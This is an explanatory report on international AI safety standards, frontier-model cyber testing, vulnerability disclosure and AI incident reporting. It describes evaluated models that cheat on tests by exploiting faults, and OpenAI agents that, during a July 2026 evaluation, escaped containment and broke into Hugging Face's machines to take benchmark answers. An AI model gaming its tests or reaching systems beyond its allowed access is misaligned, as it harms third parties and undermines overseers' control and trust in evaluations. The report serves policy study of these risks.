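# Proposals for international AI safety standards and equitable access to threat intelligence

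## What AI safety standards and threat intelligence are, and why they are discussed together

An AI safety standard is a written specification for testing an advanced AI model, securing it or reporting its failures. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, in a form that defenders can act on. Standards committees worked on the first and computer security teams on the second, mostly separately. In 2026 governments, AI companies, central bank economists and scientists began to address both in the same proposals, usually for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

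In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, for example, signatories promised both a common framework for testing frontier models and stronger early warning and reporting of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Other proposals also seek fairer access, so that warnings and the models that help defenders reach more than a few countries and large firms. OpenAI's open letter *Collective cyberdefense* asks AI companies to give model access, money and training to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources, and names hospitals, water utilities and local governments among those who need defensive AI.

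### Technical standards and how they gain force

The usual definition of a standard, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats this definition. The definition does not make compliance mandatory. Organisations adopt a standard because they find it useful or because someone with power over them insists.

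The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), the document has 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life, from secure design to secure end of life. It deals with attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The 2026 proposals for common testing are largely about the separate question of whether a model could itself mount an attack.

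Unlike a standard, a law allows a regulator or court to punish people who break it. A treaty binds the states that join it, but those states usually have to change their own laws before it affects companies. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI as one such binding instrument. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a government or company can drop with few legal consequences.

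The Paris Call is a pledge. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The signatories did agree to develop and follow common technical standards, so the pledge may prove to be the first political step towards a standard. Writing a standard will be harder than writing the pledge, because developers can promise to allow independent tests without settling which tests to use, how to run them and in what form to report the results.

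A voluntary standard can gain force through regulation, through procurement or other contracts, and through market access. As an example of regulation, IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that Australian rules in effect since 4 March 2026 oblige makers and suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet certain security requirements. These are based on EN 303 645, an older standard from ETSI, which had no power to compel those firms itself.

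A buyer can also make a standard binding by contract. For example, a health ministry can require the seller of an AI system to conform to a named standard, even if no law mentions that standard. NIST lists both procurement and regulation among US agencies' uses of standards.

Market access works more indirectly, through the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations, which people often confuse (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2022). When a member state writes a technical regulation, it must use the relevant international standard as a basis, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. (The WTO's summary, *Technical barriers to trade*, describes this only as strong encouragement.) Exporters therefore have good reason to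 follow the international standard from the start, since foreign regulators are likely to draw on it. However, the agreement covers trade in products, and it is debatable how far it applies to an AI model sold as an online service.

However a standard gets its force, someone has to check that products or organisations meet it. This is called conformity assessment, and it can involve a test, an audit or a certificate.

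### One software flaw, from discovery to public notice

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

A well-meaning person who finds a zero-day normally follows coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder tells the maker privately, and both hold back publication until a patch is ready. They wait because knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if those who run the software have no remedy, according to the *CERT Guide to CVD* from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that has handled such cases since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the early work into discovery, reporting, validation and remediation. The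 finder and the maker take part throughout. Outside coordinators and the organisations that run the software are only "sometimes included", according to CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*.

For example, the security company XBOW found a flaw in Exim, a program that moves email between servers. The flaw could have let a stranger run code on some Exim servers without logging in. The dates below come from the advisory that Exim (2026) published afterwards.

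| Date (2026) | What happened | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 May | XBOW found the flaw | The finder |
| 1 May | Federico Kirschbaum of XBOW reported it privately | Exim's maintainers |
| 5 May | The maintainers acknowledged the report and worked on a fix in private | Nobody new |
| 7 May | The maintainers wrote to a closed mailing list | Distributors of Linux, who package Exim for their users |
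| 10 May | The maintainers gave the distributors the fix | Nobody new |
| 12 May | The maintainers published the patch and the advisory | Everybody else, attackers included |

Distributors had the fix 42 hours before the public did, according to the public notice on Openwall (2026). Mail server operators learned of the flaw on 12 May, at the same time as any attacker who was paying attention. There was no workaround, so they had to upgrade. For eleven days, a small group had knowledge that an attacker would have paid for. Kirschbaum and Luksenberg (2026), in *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185)*, write that XBOW used the interval to test how far people and autonomous systems could get in developing an exploit.

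The group told about a flaw before the public varies in size. React (2025), the team behind a widely used toolkit for building websites, received a report of a maximum-severity flaw on 29 November 2025. Researchers at Meta confirmed it the next day. The team brought in hosting providers on 1 December so the providers could shield their customers, and told the public on 3 December. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in React Server Components and Next.js* (2025) and, from Bangladesh, BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) are national alerts dated 4 December. The agencies may well have known sooner. But Davidson (2025), who found the flaw, reports in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that the first working public attack code appeared about 30 hours after disclosure, and an organisation that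 waited for its national alert had less time than that.

Threat intelligence lets a defender act at each of these stages. NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Threat Intelligence* defines it as threat information that someone has analysed or enriched "to provide the necessary context for decision-making processes". The context that is useful changes from day to day. On 7 May, distributors could plan a release knowing only that a serious Exim flaw existed. On 12 May, server operators needed to know which versions the flaw affected. A few days after any disclosure, the most useful information may be whether attacks have begun and how to recognise one.

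AI puts this practice under strain. Attackers have always been able to learn about a flaw from its published patch by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take experienced engineers days, but The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how language models have cut it to less than an hour. AI also weakens the private phase. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports a software developer's discovery that a rumour of a flaw was enough for AI agents to find it, well before the public patch. Anyone the maker tells about a flaw could start such a rumour.

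### Misuse, and models that act outside their instructions

Proposals differ in which danger they cover. One is misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm, such as breaking into a bank. The other is a model acting outside its instructions or the limits its operators set, which the Paris Call's signatories treat as loss of control. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* mentions a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

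Misuse of an AI system and loss of control over one may look alike at first to the organisation whose network the system has entered, but designers of reporting schemes have to distinguish them. With misuse, the useful intelligence concerns people and their accounts, and the police have somebody to pursue. With loss of control, much of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and the remedy is to stop or change the model.

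The Paris Call covers both. ABC Color reports that the planned tests will cover malicious use in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, as well as scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) limits its initiative, INTAiC, to misuse. It argues in its white paper that structured reporting of actual AI misuse has fallen behind the testing of what models can do.

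### Why the two subjects met in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to selected partners. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, summarises the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model. The institute is what is generally called an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each requiring the model to find and exploit a planted vulnerability to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4%. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and each model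 took over the whole network in some of its attempts.

Results like these come from safety testing, but a bank's security team can also learn from them what its next attacker might be able to do. Whoever has access to such a model may be able to chain several flaws into a takeover with little human help. Aldasoro and colleagues put the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with several other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones. These figures cover running the attempt and don't imply that it would succeed, especially against a live network with people watching it. Defenders can still use both the capability scores and the costs in their planning.

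The overlap is even greater when a model is tested on real software, because the tester then holds a list of actual zero-days, the most sensitive kind of threat intelligence. This began before Mythos. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the developers of an AI system that found all twelve flaws announced on 27 January 2026 by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

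Information also has to flow the other way, because testers need reports of real attacks to know which abilities matter, but those reports are scattered. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace* argues that no single organisation has a complete picture of AI-enabled threats. According to a security report quoted in IAPP's *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, threat intelligence lags behind the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

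The BIS bulletin also has the most quoted figures on software vulnerabilities. Most publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have an identifier called a CVE ("common vulnerabilities and exposures") and a severity score of up to 10, and those that score nine or more are critical. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven critical CVEs per day in 2018–21, 10 in 2022–25 and almost 20 after 1 April 2026. They caution that AI is not the only cause, because the count also rises as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws.

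The last figure also calls for caution because it covers only the seven weeks to 18 May and starts six days before Anthropic announced a model that few people could then use. A published CVE is a flaw that somebody found and catalogued, so part of the rise may come from defenders finding more flaws. After the announcement, for example, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed about six times as many security bugs per month as before.

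Attackers do not exploit most published flaws. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, which uses data from the security firm VulnCheck, concludes that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of actual risk. However, the same data support the case for early warning. Of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, they attacked about 23% on or before the day of disclosure, and the median time to a first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

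Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for organising the exchange instead of leaving it to each firm. A bank that finds and discloses a flaw in shared software bears the cost, but every other user of that software benefits. Firms will therefore probably search and disclose less than they should, while an attacker needs only one flaw to get in.

### Four decisions

Anyone who sets up an arrangement has to decide what to standardise, what to share, with whom, and under which host.

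Candidates for standardisation include tests of dangerous capabilities, the format of incident reports, and the security of AI systems. In 2024 NIST listed testing methods and incident response plans as ready for standards, and conformity assessment as needing more scientific work. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science may be ill-founded, and that one written after the technology has moved on is useless. For frontier models, the period in which a standard could be both well-founded and useful looks short.

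The signatories of the Paris Call intend to publish test results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, but ABC Color specifies that this covers only non-sensitive results. The information defenders most want, such as unpatched flaws and early signs of an attack, needs a closed channel. So far the signatories have agreed to strengthen existing warning mechanisms and to study a dedicated one for international cooperation.

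Deciding whom to admit to a closed channel is the Exim problem on a larger scale. Each new recipient gives another defender time to prepare but also adds a possible leak. Aldasoro and colleagues consider cross-border exchange indispensable but concede that geopolitics may limit it, particularly for threat intelligence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns middle powers that siding with a leading AI country does not guarantee them access to its best models in a crisis.

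Another issue is the host institution, which would keep the standards, run the exchange and admit members. The UN secretary-general António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* argues that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce the harm caused by the present patchwork. Kerry and colleagues prefer many linked bodies, which they expect to adapt faster and to survive the failure of any one of them. According to Biometric Update, a division of labour is forming in which the UN provides a platform for coordination, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators check compliance.

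The argument for a network dates from February 2025, before Mythos, and concerns AI governance in general. The argument seems stronger for sharing principles and test methods than for sharing a list of unpatched flaws, which becomes more dangerous with each forum that has a copy. The choice of host also limits the other choices, because states and companies will give sensitive material only to a body whose members they trust.

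## Writing a common standard for testing advanced models

Suppose evaluators in Paris and Ottawa test how often the same model can break into a company network, and one team reports 60% and the other 30%. The developer may have updated the model between the tests, or one team may have let it run ten times as long. The difference could also be due to chance. A testing standard has to rule out these explanations before a government can act on a result from a laboratory it does not control.

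### What the standard has to fix

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. Evaluators who adjust prompts should do so on one set of tasks and report results on a separate set, because the adjustment may otherwise inflate the score.

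The task set also has to stay fixed, because an institute that keeps adding harder tasks cannot compare this year's average score with last year's. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute therefore compared models on the same 70 of its 96 short tasks. When it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 20 times the computing budget, each open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) still matched the same closed models. Other countries can rely more on a result that holds when the test settings change like this.

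Evaluators usually limit the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. The budget also changes a model's "time horizon", here the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. UK AISI recommends reporting scores as a curve across budgets, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving when the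 run ended.

A model also needs software to run commands and keep track of its work, and better software raises its score. Internet access can help too, but it lets a model look up answers or attack somebody outside the test. UK AISI allowed internet access in a July 2026 evaluation to match what a human attacker could use, and the agents then acted against real people and organisations. A standard that calls for internet access therefore also needs containment rules.

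Developers normally release models with filters that block help with cyberattacks. Testing a model with the filters off measures what it could do for someone who got round them, while testing with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer can get. Both results are useful, but scores from the two settings are not comparable.

How the number of attempts affects a model's score depends on how evaluators combine the results. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a common measure, pass@k, as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would have about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten, and a model with a 60% chance per attempt would almost always do so. Pass@10 therefore barely distinguishes the two models, although one is twice as reliable. It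 may still be the right measure when an attacker can easily retry, but not when the first failure sets off an alarm.

A standard must also define how a test is scored and what score counts as a pass. UK AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The model's score is 30% if only full completions count and 69% if partial progress counts. How high a score should delay a release is a political choice that better measurement can't settle.

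Evaluators also need a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats, for instance by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the task. Every model UK AISI checked for cheating attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. On the institute's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by less than three percentage points. Laboratories might therefore rank these two models differently depending on whether they count cheating runs as failures or successes.

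Finally, a standard has to specify how evaluators report uncertainty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. Allowing this choice is reasonable in guidance, but two countries would have to agree on one of the three to compare results.

### Six out of ten against three out of ten

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the BIS, reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5-Cyber in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the same counts but names the second model as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a separate release, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive with legitimate security work. The Mythos Preview result also comes from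 a newer checkpoint, or saved version, than the one that succeeded three times in April. A standard would have to identify models by exact version, because the name Mythos Preview covers both checkpoints.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. The table shows the 95% exact interval for each result, the range of true success rates that the result does not rule out at the 5% level. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

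| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Best model in the UK–US comparison of July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The last two come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

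The intervals for 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 overlap from 26% to 65%, so the two models could be equally good, or GPT-5.5 could even be better. Overlap is only a rough guide, because two intervals can overlap a little when the difference is real. Fisher's exact test is more informative because it compares the results directly. If the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, so the ranking is not established. Crisanto and colleagues add that only Mythos Preview completed the institute's other simulation, an attack on a power plant's cooling system, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result favours Mythos Preview, but it also comes from few runs.

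More runs would help and need not cost much. Evaluators would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of confirming a true gap of 60% against 30%. UK AISI puts a full-length run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the total would be around $4,000 per model. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute has also released a tool that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise.

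The difference is clearer for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its interval overlaps slightly with the interval for the model that succeeded 7 times, but equally capable models would differ by this much only about 2% of the time. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5, which also supports the ranking.

The newest models have done much better on a harder test. In December 2026 the institute published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible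 with a true success rate as low as 74%, but chance is no longer the main source of doubt about the results.

The larger doubt is how closely the simulation resembles a real network. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No human or AI team responded to the attack, and the evaluators had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A confidence interval does not reflect these differences from a real network, so a standard should require evaluators to list them next to the score, as the institute did.

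### Management standards and capability tests

Most published AI standards don't measure what a model can do. ISO and IEC write their AI standards in subcommittee 42 of their joint technical committee. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended its April 2026 meeting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The subcommittee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) calls the world's first AI management system standard. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities to named people, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

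A developer of a dangerous model can do all of that. Suppose its staff find that a new model can take over a company network unaided. They record the risk in a register, name an owner, choose safeguards and set a review date. An auditor could certify the whole process even though the model remained just as capable. The developer also decides for itself how much risk to accept. The certificate gives customers useful evidence about how the company is run, but a government that wants to know whether the model can break into a bank needs a capability test.

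A capability test, in turn, shows little about how the developer guards the model or whether anyone would notice misuse. A management standard goes out of date more slowly than a test, because the duty to assess a new model before release does not depend on what the model can do. The two work best together when the management standard requires a developer to run specified tests and act on specified results.

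Subcommittee 42 has also started work on testing. ISO (2025) published a specification, TS 42119-2, that applies an older series of software testing standards to AI systems. ISO/IEC registered a companion on red teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail) in April 2025, and SGS still listed it as under development in January 2026. Singapore has proposed another part, 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes as the first international standard for testing generative AI. It covers systems that take a written prompt and return text, so an agent that spends 15 hours attacking a network would fit poorly within its scope.

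European standards have more legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and formally recognised, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce such standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a more modest document that reviews existing methods of checking AI systems, came out a year late.

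Much of the checking under the Act concerns process. Future of Privacy Forum's *Conformity Assessment under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act's documentation duties as key to showing compliance. For general-purpose models, developers can rely on a Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. The code comes closer to a rule about capability tests, because it requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test setting. It would be a natural place to require developers to report the computing budget for every score, which would need no new science.

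### What institutes have learned from testing together

AI safety institutes have run exercises to find out whether their results are comparable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes one in which members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They created 6,000 translated prompts, tested more than 130,000 prompts related to cybersecurity and ran 40 cybersecurity tasks for agents. The exercise was partly meant to make sure that evaluations account for the nuances of each language. A further exercise on agents in July 2025 covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

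Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science developed guidance from their work that identifies several reasons why two careful laboratories can get different results. Companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money. A model's answers also vary between runs, even when evaluators set its randomness setting to zero. The guidance advises evaluators to check a sample of grades against human judgement when one AI model grades another, to compare early results with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies.

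Limited access was a more basic problem in the UK–US test of Kimi K3. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so they gave that estimate a wider interval than those for the other models. They also switched off the US models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes disclosed both the limited testing and the difference in safeguards, so readers can judge how far the comparison holds.

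The July 2026 guidance is mostly about tests in which a model answers questions and software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which is an important gap, so it doesn't fully cover The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Network members plan to take up agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### From standards to assessment criteria

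A standard can be too general for an assessor to apply. "Test the model for misuse risk", for example, does not specify what evidence would be enough. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026, with OpenAI among Appia's founders. Appia plans to supply this kind of detail by translating international standards into separate modules of testing criteria and evaluation guidelines, so that each organisation uses only the modules relevant to its part of the supply chain.

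Evidence would then pass down that chain. If a model's developer demonstrates conformity with a module, a hospital that buys a product built on the model would not have to repeat the assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*. This could save smaller buyers a lot of work, but they would need to know when the evidence expires. Mythos Preview went from 3 completions to 6 under the same name. Luck may explain some of that increase, but a buyer who relied on the April result could still have had an outdated picture of the model.

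OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sets out what a report on a frontier model should disclose: the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The government testing institutes ask for largely the same elements, so they and at least one leading developer already agree on what a report should contain. Disclosure is the easier part, though, and Appia's criteria will constrain a developer only if they also set test results that a model must achieve.

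### Keeping a standard current and its tests secret

Models change within months, but standards bodies take years to agree on a text. Even UK AISI has trouble keeping its own tests hard enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On the institute's short tasks, the best models also succeed so often without a cap on tokens that it cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

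The usual answer is to have a slow, inclusive body write the rules on budgets, attempts and uncertainty, which should hold for any model, and a smaller group replace the tasks whenever models become too capable for them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the drawback of using a small group. It rates the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a group of like-minded governments, as high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy.

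The network of institutes offers some evidence that a smaller group can move quickly. It published a list of agreed practices in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and full guidance five months later. It did so partly by postponing the hardest kinds of test, and its guidance is not binding. The approach still looks right, but someone would have to fund replacement tests indefinitely.

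Another difficulty is that a public test's questions and answers can leak into later models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Evaluators can keep the questions or answers private, or write new tasks from recent material. ExploitBench, the public set of 41 tasks in the Kimi K3 comparison, uses only flaws found after 2023, which helps for a while. Models can also search for answers during the test. According to Crisanto and colleagues, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get solutions to the benchmark they had been told to solve. Private tests are safer, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions were any good.

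Some tests are too dangerous to publish, since a set of tasks on exploiting real flaws would help attackers directly. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for selective disclosure, in which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive cyber or weapons data and the details of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Other governments then need a reason to trust the withheld part. Evaluators can record their plan before they receive the model, which makes it harder to adjust the test to get a desired result. Two institutes can also run the same secret tasks separately and publish both scores with uncertainty intervals. Each could then check the other's work, but a country without its own institute would still have to take the results on trust.

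## Agreeing what counts as an AI incident and how it is reported

Incident reports record what a model did, often in conditions no tester had thought of, while test results only estimate what it could do. A country without its own institute can also learn from these reports. Few governments require them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists only China and the EU as having mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, but the rules differ enough that the same event can be reportable under EU rules but not California's, as seems to have happened in July 2026.

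### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off their cyber filters and tried to keep them off the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to take the answers to the test. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they seem to have done so without express instruction from any human.

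Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* adds that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Nobody was physically injured, and the financial damage appears to have been limited.

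Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see the damage, while OpenAI had records of which models had caused it and what task they were doing. A reporting standard should therefore accept reports from victims as well as developers, and ask both for details, such as exact times, that would let somebody match their reports.

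### What a reporting standard has to settle

The definition of an AI incident matters most because it determines which events people hear about. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defines the term broadly. It counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses.

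The EU's AI Act lists similar harms but requires most of them to be serious. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* raises the related problem of how to apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly.

Some definitions are also hard to apply because they depend on how people interpret a model's behaviour. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the Hugging Face incident a "loss of human control". Khlaaf attributes the incident to faulty reward functions in a task that people had directed the AI to do. That may well be right, but Hugging Face lost the same data under either description. A reporting duty would be easier to apply if it depended on facts an engineer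 can check, such as whether the system entered a computer that its operator had no permission to use.

Counting near misses gives earlier warning but produces more reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, use the OECD's incident monitor to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor draws on news coverage, so part of the rise probably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. Even so, an office with a few analysts could not investigate thousands of cases a year. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

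Deadlines involve a similar compromise, since an early report is usually incomplete. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a simple notice while it is still containing the problem and a full account afterwards. The standard also has to specify when the reporting period starts. It usually starts when the developer discovers the incident, but OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face six days after it had ended, and a 24-hour deadline would not have made up for that delay.

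A reporting system also has to specify who receives the report and how much of it the public sees. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but it also keeps those details from other developers who might make the same mistake.

Employees need protection if they are to report incidents that their company keeps quiet. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose certain risks, or from using contracts to stop them, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The term covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer without those duties who noticed strange network traffic might therefore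 not be protected.

Companies want to know that a report won't count against them. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California has made no such promise to OpenAI, and its attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the security and monitoring of its tests. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Disclosure should not give a company immunity for careless testing. But a company that is sued after coming forward voluntarily may hesitate to report the next incident, which is an argument for making reports compulsory for all developers.

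### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules for advanced models, including the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

| Rule | What counts | Near misses | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | Only certain deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
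| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four kinds | As in California | 72 hours | New York State |
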